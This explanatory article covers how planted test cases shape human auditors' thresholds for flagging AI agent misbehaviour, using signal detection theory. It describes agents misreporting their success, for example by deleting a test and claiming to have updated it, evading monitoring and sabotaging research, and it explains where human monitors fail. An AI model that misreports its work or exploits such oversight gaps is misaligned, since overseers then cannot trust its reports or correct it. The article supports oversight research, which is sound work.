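# How the mix of planted test cases shifts human auditors' thresholds for flagging AI misbehaviour

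## What planted cases are and what an auditor's threshold is

A planted case is a known example of misbehaviour that an organisation adds, unmarked, to the records its human reviewers read. Airports have long done this with baggage screeners, by showing them images of weapons that are not in any real bag. Organisations that run AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) can do the same with their auditors, who read records of the agents' actions and decide whether to flag each one for investigation. The number of planted cases auditors see, and how well hidden the misbehaviour in them is, may change how much evidence they want before they flag any record, including records of real misbehaviour.

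### The queue

Suppose an auditor has 1,000 transcripts to review. Each records a session with a coding agent: the request, the agent's written reasoning, the commands it ran and its closing summary. Nearly all of them are harmless. In one, the agent's task was to update a set of software tests. It failed to update one of them, deleted it, and then said in its summary that it had updated the tests.

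That session is one of the 8,600 real coding sessions that Zhang (2026) studied for the research organisation Transluce in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*. About 2% of the sessions contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring. At that rate, the auditor's 1,000 transcripts would contain about 20 severe cases of misrepresented success, and a reader who trusts the summaries would miss many of them.

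Other misbehaviour is far rarer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, searched roughly 481 million transcripts, many of them from its own testing and training, for security incidents in which a model had internet access. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents the company already knew about, or one in about 120 million transcripts, so an auditor reading at random would be very unlikely to see one.

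Few auditors will read randomly chosen records, because software filters them first. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a series of automated layers, from probes of a model's internal activity to automated investigation, followed by a human response. People will probably keep that final role for some time. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, part of the research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, starts from the expectation that a person will eventually have to confirm any costly action that an automated filter prompts. Filtering makes misbehaviour less rare in the human's queue than in the raw records, but the filters also pass along many harmless transcripts that merely look odd.

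### Why organisations plant cases

The most familiar reason to plant cases is to check that auditors are paying attention. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that the more a machine does by itself, the less practised and alert its operator becomes, and the less prepared for the rare moment when the machine fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this observation to the oversight of AI agents. People who approve an agent's requests all day stop looking closely at them. One remedy the paper proposes is for deployers to plant known errors, called "canaries", in an agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them. A miss could trigger a break, a rotation to other work or retraining. This is a position paper, and it reports no trial of canaries with overseers of AI agents.

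Planting also lets an organisation measure what auditors miss, because it knows the right answer for each planted case in advance. In a queue of real transcripts, nobody knows what the auditor missed, since a transcript passed as harmless usually gets no second look. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar use of planting in a workplace test of how well people work with an AI assistant. One type of question asks candidates to check a draft from the assistant that contains planted errors. The designers first tried instructing the model to state something false about the candidate's materials, but it refused, and sometimes explained why, which revealed the plant. Now a program inserts the errors after the model has replied.

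The last use of planted cases is to train auditors. After auditors give their verdict, an organisation can tell them whether the case was planted and what was wrong with it. This is seldom possible with real transcripts, because the right verdict is often still in dispute.

These uses can conflict. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers can use the data in performance reviews. They also warn that it is open to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop measuring well once people aim at it. An auditor whose standing depends on catching planted cases has a reason to get good at recognising them, which is a different skill from spotting misbehaviour.

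Planting cases changes both the prevalence and the subtlety of misbehaviour in the queue. Prevalence is the share of cases that contain misbehaviour, real or planted. If the organisation adds 50 planted cases to the 1,000 transcripts, 20 of which contain real misbehaviour, prevalence rises from 2% to nearly 7% (70 in 1,050). Subtlety is how hard the misbehaviour is to spot. The 50 planted cases could all be blatant, such as an agent that wipes a production database and says so in its reasoning, or they could all be as subtle as the deleted test. Prevalence is the same either way, but the auditor may form a different idea of what misbehaviour looks like. For the very rare kinds of incident that Anthropic searched for, practically every example an auditor sees at work will be planted, so the organisation determines almost all of the auditor's experience of them.

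### Two curves and a threshold

To tell whether the mix of planted cases changes an auditor's standards, we need to separate those standards from the auditor's skill. Signal detection theory provides a way to do this. Psychologists have used it since the mid-twentieth century to study how people pick out faint signals from noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people who look for inaccurate and unfair outputs of AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) also treats monitoring AI as a signal detection task.

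The theory assumes that each transcript leaves the auditor with an overall impression of suspiciousness, on a scale from low to high. Most harmless transcripts look innocent, some look slightly off, and a few look terrible because the agent got confused and made a mess that harmed nobody. A graph of how often each level of suspiciousness occurs among harmless transcripts is a bell curve. Transcripts with misbehaviour form a second bell curve, centred at a higher level of suspiciousness. The curves overlap because some misbehaviour looks less suspicious than some honest mistakes.

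The auditor sets a threshold on this line (psychologists call it the criterion), flagging everything above it and passing everything below it. Flagging misbehaviour is a hit and passing it is a miss. Flagging a harmless transcript is a false alarm and passing it is a correct rejection. The hit rate H is the share of misbehaviour that the auditor flags, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of harmless transcripts that the auditor flags. Together, these two rates summarise all four outcomes.

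A lower threshold catches more misbehaviour but raises more false alarms, and a higher one does the reverse. To improve H without worsening F, the auditor needs the two curves to lie further apart. The distance between them is the auditor's sensitivity, written d' ("d-prime"). Sensitivity depends on the auditor, the case and the working conditions. Subtle misbehaviour lies closer to the harmless curve than blatant misbehaviour does. *Keeping an Eye on AI* lists poor interfaces, too little time, and lapses of attention, motivation or training among the things that can keep an overseer from noticing the relevant cues.

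We can't observe the curves or the threshold directly, but we can work both out from the two rates using the inverse normal function, z. It converts a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve with that proportion of the curve below it, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, because half of the curve lies below the middle, z(84%) is about 1, and z(16%) is about −1.

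Let the harmless curve have its middle at 0, let the misbehaviour curve have its middle at d', and give both the same spread. If the auditor's threshold stands at a point k on the line, the share of harmless transcripts above it gives z(F) = −k, and the share of misbehaviour above it gives z(H) = d' − k. Subtracting one from the other removes k:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

Averaging the two and reversing the sign gives the position of the threshold relative to the point midway between the curves:

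c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

When c is 0, the threshold is at the midpoint. A positive c means the auditor needs more evidence than that before flagging, and a negative c means the auditor needs less.

Two hypothetical auditors read the same 1,000 transcripts, 20 of which contain misbehaviour. Auditor A flags 84% of the transcripts with misbehaviour and 16% of the harmless ones. Auditor B flags 50% of the transcripts with misbehaviour and 2.3% of the harmless ones.

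| | Auditor A | Auditor B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, H | 84% | 50% |
| False-alarm rate, F | 16% | 2.3% |
| z(H) | 1 | 0 |
| z(F) | −1 | −2 |
| Sensitivity, d' | 2 | 2 |
| Threshold, c | 0 | 1 |
| Flagged, of 20 with misbehaviour | 17 | 10 |
| Flagged, of 980 harmless | 157 | 23 |

A and B have the same d', which means they distinguish misbehaviour from honest muddle equally well. B misses ten cases to A's three because B wants more evidence before flagging, and B would get A's results if B adopted A's threshold. Comparing only their hits therefore makes B look like a much weaker auditor than B is.

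It is not obvious that B should. Only 17 of A's 174 flags are real cases, about one in ten, compared with about one in three of B's. Peh and colleagues give the standard rule for the threshold with the best expected value. A checker should flag a case when the evidence favours "error" over "no error" by more than a certain ratio. That ratio is the odds against an error, multiplied by how much it matters to get an error-free case right relative to a case with an error. At 2% prevalence the odds against misbehaviour are 49 to 1. A's threshold is where the two curves cross and the evidence is evenly balanced, so it is ideal only if getting a case of misbehaviour right matters 49 times as much as getting a harmless one right. B's threshold, where the evidence favours misbehaviour by about 7 to 1, is ideal if it matters a little under 7 times as much. An organisation that fears a rare disaster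 may well want A's threshold, while one with only three investigators and a backlog may have to settle for B's.

### Why the hit rate is not enough

If a planting programme counts only how many plants each auditor catches, the difference between A and B looks like a difference in skill. Such a programme also rewards suspicion, because an auditor who flags everything gets a perfect score. Peh and colleagues make this point about tests that score only hits, and their remedy is to set true but surprising statements beside the planted errors and score both. The equivalent in an audit queue is the benign look-alike, a harmless case that the organisation has picked because it resembles misbehaviour. For example, an agent might delete a test because the feature it tested no longer exists, and report the deletion. Flags on such cases provide the false-alarm rate for hard harmless cases, which is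 an input to both formulas. Getting trustworthy estimates from a modest number of plants is a further problem.

An auditor can miss a canary because of low sensitivity or a high threshold, and the right response depends on which. Mitchell and colleagues therefore conclude too much when they call missed canaries "direct evidence of degraded judgement". A tired auditor who no longer takes in what the transcript contains has lost sensitivity, and a break or retraining may help. An auditor who noticed the deleted test, thought it a bit odd and let it go has a high threshold, which rest will not necessarily lower. That auditor may need to hear that the organisation would rather accept more false alarms than miss such cases.

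Data from real auditors show how much a change in threshold can affect hit and false-alarm rates. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) gave 25 people the full records of AI safety experiments. A human researcher, standing in for a misaligned AI, had sabotaged some of the experiments and done others honestly. Auditors had 90 minutes per record, with help from AI tools, and ended each audit by stating the probability that the experiment was sabotaged. Because the auditors gave probabilities rather than verdicts, the researchers could apply any threshold to the same 104 audits. Flagging every audit at 54% or more gave a hit rate of 51% and a false-alarm rate of 31%. Lowering the threshold to 30% raised the hit rate to 82% and the false-alarm rate to 73%.

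The 54% cut-off corresponds to a c of about 0.2 and the 30% cut-off to a c of about −0.8, a shift of one unit, which is as large as the gap between A and B. Sensitivity was poor at both cut-offs, with a d' of roughly 0.5 and 0.3, and the auditors as a group did not separate sabotaged from honest work significantly better than chance. Lowering the cut-off raised the hit rate by 31 percentage points and the false-alarm rate by 42. No threshold works well when sensitivity is this low, so an organisation would do better to improve its tools and its choice of auditors before adjusting its mix of test cases. Shenoy and colleagues suggest that sabotaged and honest work are hard to tell apart partly because honest research is also full of errors, dead ends and questionable choices, which look suspicious to someone hunting for sabotage.

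In that study the researchers, not the auditors, moved the cut-off. The mix stayed fixed, so we can't tell from the study whether auditors would move their own thresholds if it changed. The auditors knew that each record had an even chance of being sabotaged, and they learned the truth after every audit. A working queue differs on both counts. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if only 1% of records contained sabotage, and auditors performed as they did in the study, about 1.6% of the audits flagged at a 50% cut-off would be real catches. Auditors who faced that many false alarms would be unlikely to keep flagging at the same rate.

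### Does the mix move the threshold?

AISI counts this among the open problems of human auditing. In its agenda, it calls for work on "cognitive biases that result from data imbalance" and describes an auditor who struggles to stay attentive because nearly all the data is fine and failures are rare. Attention mainly affects d'. The imbalance could also raise c, and an attentive auditor with a higher threshold may still fail to flag the deleted test.

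The mix of planted cases might move c in either direction. People who search for rare targets tend to miss more of them, largely because their thresholds rise (the low-prevalence effect), which suggests that planting more cases would make auditors readier to flag. But in some judgment tasks, people widen a category as its members become scarce and begin to count borderline cases they used to let pass (prevalence-induced concept change). If auditors do this, planting more cases would make them flag less. The subtlety of the planted cases may also matter. The psychologist Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory holds that people judge each case by its place among the others they have seen. If so, a queue seeded with wiped databases could make one missing test seem minor.

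No published experiment appears to have varied the subtlety of planted AI misbehaviour and measured how human auditors' thresholds changed. The evidence comes from other tasks, such as screening baggage, labelling medical images and judging strangers' conduct, so applying it to AI auditing is an extrapolation.

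## Measuring the threshold from planted cases

An organisation can use its planted cases to estimate its auditors' threshold and check whether it moves, but it must decide what counts as misbehaviour and grade how subtle each case is before any auditor sees it. It then adds benign look-alikes, records the auditors' judgments, estimates sensitivity and threshold, and compares the results over time. Most of the methods below are extrapolated from baggage screening, laboratory psychology and phishing exercises, in which companies send fake scam emails to their own staff.

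### Fixing the right answers

A hit rate means little until someone has written down which cases contain misbehaviour (the ground truth). Planting a fault is not enough to establish this, because people can disagree about whether the fault counts. To check the automated judges in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), a human reviewer assessed 30 records without seeing the judges' verdicts. The reviewer disagreed with the judges three times. Each time, the agent had edited a file when the user had only asked a question, but had changed only comments or documentation. The written definition covered any edit, but the reviewer had silently exempted trivial ones. An auditor who exempted a planted case in the same way would seem to have missed it.

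The people who set the ground truth should also work without seeing anyone else's labels. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), one author reviewed 90 agent records with the automatic labels in view, and confirmed every label in a single step for 67 of them. Agreement on whether the agent's final answer was correct was 100%, and all of it came from those one-step confirmations. Agreement can also be high because nearly every case is negative. The reviewer judged that the agent had not genuinely verified its work in 75 of 81 records, so a detector that always answered no would have agreed 93% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was only 0.29 for the real detector.

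An auditor can flag the right record for the wrong reason, so the organisation has to decide what counts as a hit. In the sabotage study by Shenoy and colleagues, the saboteur wrote a description of every sabotage, and the researchers compared it with the auditors' explanations. No auditor identified any part of the two attacks that the saboteur expected to be hardest to catch, yet the auditors were no less suspicious of those records than of others. To estimate a threshold, the organisation should count flags regardless of the reason given, since a false alarm has no correct reason to compare it with. But it should also record the reasons and report separately how often auditors found what it had planted.

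### Grading subtlety without going in a circle

The subtlety of a planted case has to be graded by something other than how often auditors miss it, and the grade has to stay fixed. Otherwise, if auditors raised their threshold and began to miss more cases, those cases would be graded as subtler, and the change in the auditors would not show up in the figures.

Phishing exercises offer a precedent. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed the Phish Scale to rate how hard a fake scam email is for people to detect, and *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023) explains how to apply it. The rater first counts the cues that might give the email away, using a list of 23 types such as spelling errors, a disguised link or a generic greeting. Up to 8 cues counts as "few", 9 to 14 as "some", and 15 or more as "many".

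The rater next scores "premise alignment", which is how well the email's story fits the recipients' work. It has five elements, each scored from 0 to 8 in steps of two. Four of them make the email more convincing: it mimics a workplace process, it is relevant to the recipients' jobs, it fits current events, and it makes them worry about not clicking. The fifth is how much training or warning the recipients have had, and the rater subtracts it from the sum of the others. A result of 10 or less is weak alignment, 11 to 17 is medium, and 18 or more is strong. For example, if a fake invoice sent to a finance department scores 6, 8, 2 and 4 on the first four elements and 4 for training, its alignment is 16, which is medium. If it also has only six cues, its rating is "very difficult".

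These grades predict behaviour. In an exercise with 12,511 people at a US financial technology firm, 7.0% clicked on the easy emails and 15.0% on the hard ones (Rozema and Davis, 2025, *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*).

An organisation could build a similar scale for transcripts. The cues for the deleted test would include the deletion command in the log and the mismatch between the agent's summary and the files. Premise alignment would correspond to how natural the act looks in context, and deleting a test file looks fairly natural during test maintenance. The scale should leave out the training element. That element helps in interpreting click rates, but it would lower a case's grade as the auditors gained experience, and the grade has to stay fixed if it is used to measure them.

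The other approach is to have people who will not be among the auditors grade the cases. They can rate the cases or audit them, in which case their detection rates serve as the grades. A rating from the person who wrote the planted case is not enough. In the sabotage study, the saboteur's ratings of how easy each attack would be to detect had a correlation of 0.53 with the human auditors' results, which accounts for a little over a quarter of the variation. AI forecasts of the same results had correlations between −0.05 and 0.71.

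A panel's detection rates depend on its threshold for flagging as well as on how subtle the cases are. But if every panel member reads the same cases in the same mix, a strict threshold will lower the rates for all the cases and leave their order mostly unchanged. The rates will grade subtlety only coarsely, because a case that five of ten readers catch could have a true detection rate anywhere from roughly 20% to 80%. That is enough to sort cases into two or three classes, but not much more finely.

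### Look-alikes and confidence ratings

An organisation can't trust its false-alarm rate unless it includes cases it knows are harmless. *Evaluation of Security Training and Awareness Programs* (2021) makes this point about phishing exercises, where some measures of detection require legitimate emails as well as fake ones. The same problem arises in airports, where threat image projection software inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes a system for cabin bags that logged an alarm whenever a screener rejected a bag with no projected weapon. The rate of these alarms ranged from 0% to 19% across screeners, but some of the bags may have held real weapons. Similarly, when an auditor flags an ordinary transcript, the flag could be a false alarm or a correct detection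 of misbehaviour.

The version for hold luggage solved this by projecting whole bags. Half of the images were harmless, and each bag with a bomb also appeared without it. The equivalent for the deleted test would be the same session with the test properly updated, shown to a different auditor so that no auditor sees both. Comparing responses to the two versions shows whether auditors are reacting to the misbehaviour or to the kind of session it appears in. Look-alikes from other sessions are still useful, because real queues contain many harmless cases that look odd for reasons no planted case shares.

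Auditors should rate their confidence from 1 to 5 each time they flag or pass a case. Their answers then fall into ten ordered categories, from a confident pass to a confident flag. Each of the nine boundaries between categories can be treated as a threshold, with its own hit rate and false-alarm rate. The extra thresholds help with two of the problems described below.

### Telling a raised threshold from poorer sight

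Suppose an auditor's hit rate on a fixed set of planted cases drops from 80% in January to 60% in June. The table shows two hypothetical explanations. As before, k is the threshold's distance from the middle of the harmless curve, which equals −z(F).

| | January | June, stricter | June, poorer sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, H | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate, F | 20% | 8% | 20% |
| Sensitivity, d' | 1.68 | 1.66 | 1.09 |
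| Threshold from the harmless curve, k | 0.84 | 1.41 | 0.84 |
| Threshold from the midpoint, c | 0 | 0.58 | 0.29 |

The hit rate is the same in both June scenarios, and only the false-alarm rate differs. If the auditor now flags far fewer look-alikes, the threshold has risen, but if the auditor flags as many as before, the misbehaviour has become harder for them to detect.

The rise in c in the final column of the last row is misleading, because the auditor demands exactly as much apparent evidence as in January. c rises because it measures the threshold from the midpoint between the curves, and the midpoint shifts when the misbehaviour curve moves closer to the harmless one. k is safer for tracking an auditor over time, provided the look-alikes stay the same.

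A rate of exactly 0 or 1 also causes problems, because its z is infinite. An auditor who flags none of 20 look-alikes, for example, gets an infinite d'. The usual remedy is the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to each of the four counts (hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections), so that 0 out of 20 becomes 0.5 out of 21, or 2.4%. Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, used simulations to compare it with a rule that replaces only the extreme rates, turning 0 into 1/(2N) and 1 into 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of cases. The log-linear correction was generally less biased, and its errors always made d' too low, while the replacement rule could make it too low or too high. Both were inaccurate when thresholds were extreme. For an observer with a true d' of 1 who flagged 95% of harmless cases, the replacement rule gave an average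 estimate of 0.56 from 100 trials. Hautus recommends applying the log-linear correction to all the data, including auditors with no extreme rates, and collecting confidence ratings, which make extreme rates rarer.

No correction removes the effect of sample size. If an auditor flags none of 20 look-alikes, k is 1.98 after the log-linear correction. If the same auditor had flagged none of 200, k would be 2.81. The larger sample does justify more confidence that the auditor is strict, but a manager who compared the two figures might think the threshold had jumped. Miller (1996), in *The sampling distribution of d'*, showed that sample size also distorts comparisons of sensitivity. He simulated experiments in which everyone had a true d' of 2.56, but half the people judged 20 cases of each kind and half judged 80. The group with fewer cases came out as significantly more sensitive in 8.8% of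 the experiments, compared with the 2.5% expected by chance. The simplest protection is to compare estimates based on equal numbers of cases.

### When the curves differ in width

The formula for d' assumes that the harmless curve and the misbehaviour curve are equally wide. In baggage screening they are probably not. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, analysed an experiment in which 31 professional screeners judged 128 bags, half of them containing a prohibited item. For half of the bags the screeners decided as they would at work. For the rest, they were to pass a bag only if they could recognise every object in it as harmless, which lowers the threshold. Ten screeners hardly changed their behaviour, and the analysis left them out. The others gave these averages:

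| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | d_a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items known from training, usual threshold | 79% | 9% | 2.25 | 2.03 |
| Items known from training, lower threshold | 90% | 25% | 2.01 | 2.08 |
| Novel items, usual threshold | 58% | 9% | 1.63 | 1.28 |
| Novel items, lower threshold | 71% | 25% | 1.27 | 1.19 |

A measure of sensitivity should not change when only the threshold does, but d' fell for both kinds of item. Eye-tracking gave no sign that the screeners had searched less well, since they looked at the prohibited item about as often under either instruction. The measure in the last column held roughly steady. It allows for curves of different widths:

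d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × (z(H) − s × z(F))

Here, s is the width of the harmless curve divided by the width of the target curve. When s is 1, d_a equals d'. The table uses 0.6, which earlier studies of baggage screening had suggested. In a second experiment, Sterchi and colleagues estimated s from the confidence ratings of 122 screeners and found an average of 0.54.

This may be because prohibited items vary a lot in how hard they are to recognise, which spreads out their curve. A set of planted cases that ranges from wiped databases to deleted tests might well have the same effect, and d' would then be misleading. In the table, d' for novel items rises from 1.27 at the lower threshold to 1.63 at the usual one. A manager who saw only d' would conclude that the auditors had become better at recognising misbehaviour, when they had only raised their threshold and were missing more of it.

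An s of 0.6 does not suit every calculation, however. Sterchi and colleagues point out that such a low value makes no sense when sensitivity is poor, because it implies that people do worse than chance over part of the range. The pooled figures at the two cut-offs in the sabotage study imply an s of about 0.8, though that estimate rests on only 104 audits. The shape of the curves is also in some doubt. Hofer and Schwaninger, in *Reliable and Valid Measures of Threat Detection Performance in X-ray Screening*, found that hit and false-alarm rates for bombs fitted two straight lines better than the smooth curve that the standard theory predicts, and recommended reporting a measure called A' as well as d'. But A' also fell in the later experiment when screeners lowered their threshold, so it does not solve the problem.

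Sterchi and colleagues advise starting with the raw rates. If hits rise while false alarms fall, auditors have got better at telling the cases apart, and no model is needed to see it. If both rates move in the same direction, they suggest calculating sensitivity twice, with s at 0.5 and at 1. For the stricter auditor in the January and June example, sensitivity barely changes when s is 1, but falls from 1.60 to 1.21 when s is 0.5. The fall in false alarms still shows that the threshold rose. Those two rates alone can't show whether the auditor also got worse at telling the cases apart, but confidence ratings would help by providing an estimate of s.

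### Several grades of subtlety, one false-alarm rate

An organisation that plants both subtle and blatant cases gets a hit rate for each class, but usually only one false-alarm rate, because a harmless case does not belong to a class of misbehaviour. Suppose an auditor catches 90% of blatant cases and 30% of subtle ones, and flags 10% of harmless look-alikes. Sensitivity is 2.56 for the blatant cases and 0.76 for the subtle ones. A single threshold, with k at 1.28, produces all three rates, but the formula for c gives 0 for the blatant cases and 0.90 for the subtle ones, which wrongly suggests that the auditor is stricter about subtle misbehaviour. Because the classes share a false-alarm rate, an auditor who happens to flag two look-alikes too many will also appear less sensitive to every class.

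Pooling the classes causes a different error. Suppose the organisation plants 10 blatant and 30 subtle cases in the spring, and this auditor catches 9 of each, a pooled hit rate of 45%. In the autumn it plants 30 blatant and 10 subtle cases, and the auditor catches 27 and 3. The pooled rate rises to 75%, although the auditor's hit rate for each class has not changed. Dawkins and Jacobs similarly warn that click rates do not provide a complete picture without the difficulty of the emails. The organisation should report each class separately, or weight the classes in the same proportions every time.

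Differences in difficulty can also look like changes over time. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a large, long-running study of one company's staff, used eight fake emails, some of which fooled many more people than others. The study therefore randomised the order in which large groups of participants received them. If everyone had received the hardest email last, the staff would have seemed to get worse at spotting them.

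### How much a small sample can show

An auditor who catches 10 out of 20 planted cases has a measured hit rate of 50%, with a margin of about 22 percentage points either way (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20)), so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 72%. Even catching all 20 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 14%, by the exact method that Peh and colleagues use to decide how many trial runs a test question needs.

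Sensitivity is even harder to estimate, because it combines the errors in two rates. Miller calculated the variance of d' for samples of various sizes. With a true d' of 1 and 16 cases of each kind, the estimate has a margin of error of about 1.0 either way, so a moderately skilled auditor could score close to 0 or 2. With 64 cases of each kind, the margin shrinks to 0.46. His figures imply smaller margins for the threshold k, about 0.7 with 16 look-alikes and 0.33 with 64. Detecting a change between two periods takes more cases than measuring either period alone.

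Hofer and Schwaninger tested whether threat-image scores reliably distinguish individual screeners by comparing each screener's hit rates on odd- and even-numbered days. If the scores reflect lasting differences between screeners, the two rates should correlate. For 333 cabin-bag screeners using a standard image library, the correlation was 0.19 with one month of data and only 0.33 with seven. For 74 hold-luggage screeners using a harder library of about 1,000 images, it was 0.70 after one month and above 0.9 after six.

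The extra months of data barely improved the cabin-bag scores, so the amount of data can't be the whole explanation. Nearly all the cabin-bag screeners caught nearly everything, so there was little difference between them to measure. The software also inserted weapon images into whichever real bag came along, so one screener might get a gun in an empty holdall and another the same gun behind a laptop. In hold luggage, each bomb image came with a fixed bag. Hofer and Schwaninger recommend pooling data over time and using a large, representative library of varied difficulty, perhaps without the very easiest and hardest items. Planted cases of AI misbehaviour so blatant that every auditor catches them would likewise show little difference between auditors.

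The hold-luggage screeners also differed widely in their false-alarm rates, so some of the stable variation in their hit rates may have come from stable differences in their thresholds. Pooling six months of data to rate one auditor also hides any change of threshold within those months. Pooling across auditors over a short period is a better way to see whether a new mix has shifted thresholds. A multilevel model can do this even if some auditors have read far more cases than others. *Functions for traditional and multilevel approaches to signal detection theory* explains that the standard theory is equivalent to a probit regression, a common statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes. The multilevel version estimates the group's threshold and each auditor's departure from it at the same time.

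### Probe cases

None of this yet shows that the mix caused a change. If an organisation replaces its subtle planted cases with blatant ones and hit rates rise, the auditors may have changed, or the cases may be easier. Probe cases distinguish these explanations by presenting a fixed set of borderline cases, word for word, under both mixes. Because the probes are identical, a difference in how often auditors flag them must come from the auditors. If auditors were randomly assigned to mixes, it is reasonable to attribute that difference to the mix. Test designers do something similar when they put the same "anchor" questions into two versions of a test. Peh and colleagues propose doing this whenever the AI model in their test changes.

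Probes should be borderline cases because a shift in threshold changes their flag rate the most. Suppose the threshold rises by half a unit. Auditors who used to flag a probe 50% of the time will now flag it 31% of the time, a fall of 19 points. If they used to flag a blatant case 98% of the time, they will now flag it 94% of the time, a change that would be very hard to detect in a small sample. The separate panel can identify borderline cases, which are those that about half of its members flag.

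The planted cases need to include harmless probes as well as probes with misbehaviour. Suppose the flag rate on misbehaviour falls from 50% to 31%. If the rate on harmless probes also falls, from 30% to 15%, both rates have dropped by about 0.5 in z-score, as they would if the auditors had raised their threshold. If the rate on harmless probes stays at 30%, the auditors have become worse at spotting the misbehaviour.

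Before auditors see a probe, they need to read enough of the new mix for it to affect them. They should get no feedback on probes, because feedback would teach them the answers, and the probes must be few enough that they hardly alter the mix. An auditor who has seen a probe before may answer from memory, so each auditor should see half of the probes under one mix and half under the other, with the halves swapped for other auditors. The organisation should also change one thing at a time. If it doubles the number of planted cases and makes them blatant in the same week, it can tell from the probes that the threshold moved, but not which change moved it.

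## Setting the number of planted cases and the feedback auditors get

Adding planted cases makes misbehaviour more common in the queue, so an auditor who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should need less evidence to flag a case. People often do lower their thresholds when misbehaviour becomes more common, but sometimes they raise them. Which way they go seems to depend largely on whether they find out if their earlier decisions were right.

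### The threshold that minimises mistakes

As before, let the harmless curve have its middle at 0 and the misbehaviour curve at d', with the same spread. Each transcript leaves an impression at some point x on the scale of suspiciousness. Dividing the height of the misbehaviour curve at x by the height of the harmless curve gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the impression favours misbehaviour. For two bell curves of equal width, the likelihood ratio is:

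exp(d' × x − d'² / 2)

If p is the prevalence, flagging has the lower expected cost whenever the likelihood ratio is greater than β ("beta"):

β = ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

This is the ratio in the standard rule that Peh and colleagues give. Setting the two expressions equal, taking logarithms and solving for x gives the best position for the threshold, measured from the middle of the harmless curve:

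k = d'/2 + ln(β) / d'

The first term is the midpoint between the curves, so the second term is the ideal value of c. It is 0 when β is 1, and it rises as misbehaviour becomes rarer or false alarms become more harmful. Because the formula divides ln(β) by d', auditors who are poor at telling the cases apart should move their thresholds further than skilled ones when prevalence changes.

For an auditor with a d' of 2, the formula gives:

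| Prevalence | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | β | Best threshold, k | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 1 | 9 | 2.10 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 2% | 1 | 49 | 2.95 | 17% | 0.2% |
| 2% | 50 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 84% | 16% |

The threshold in the third row is correct for an auditor who weighs all mistakes equally, even though it misses most of the misbehaviour. In 1,000 transcripts, 20 of which contain misbehaviour, this auditor misses about 17 cases and raises one or two false alarms, for a total of about 18 mistakes. A threshold at the midpoint would catch 17 of the 20 cases but raise more than 150 false alarms. Flagging nothing would produce 20 mistakes, so at this prevalence the auditor is barely more useful than having no auditor.

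A raised threshold is therefore a mistake only if it doesn't match how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Suppose the organisation considers one miss as bad as 50 false alarms. Per 1,000 transcripts, the errors of the auditor in the third row are then as bad as about 830 false alarms, compared with about 310 for the auditor in the fourth row. The two are equally skilled, but the first acted as if a miss and a false alarm were equally bad.

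In the earlier example, planting 50 cases raised the prevalence, p, from 2% to nearly 7%, which would lower β from 49 to 14. An auditor who weighs all mistakes equally and adjusts perfectly to the new queue would lower k from 2.95 to 2.32. This would raise the hit rate for both real and planted cases from 17% to 37%.

But the planted cases do not make real misbehaviour any more likely. The lower threshold is an improvement only because the auditor was giving too little weight to misses, and planting is an indirect way to correct that. It also adds a lot of work, since bringing this auditor to the threshold in the fourth row would take 980 planted cases for every 1,000 real transcripts.

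Telling auditors how serious a miss is would take much less effort, but they may not fully act on it. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023) gave people different rewards for finding different targets. When the rarer targets carried the higher rewards, prevalence affected search more than reward did, although unequal rewards did help people find rare targets.

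### Rare targets usually raise the threshold

The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues began the modern research on rare targets in 2005. In their search task, people missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025) in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues had people search simulated baggage X-rays for guns and knives, and misses again rose considerably as prevalence fell from 50% to 2%. The main cause was a higher threshold, which made people less likely to call an ambiguous object a weapon, according to Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*.

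Many studies have since found this low-prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition where 1–30% of displays contained a target with one where about half did. On average, thresholds were 1.8 standard deviations higher at low prevalence, where one standard deviation is the typical spread of thresholds among the people in a study. Sensitivity did not change reliably. Each additional percentage point of difference in prevalence between the two conditions was associated with a further rise in threshold of about 0.05 standard deviations.

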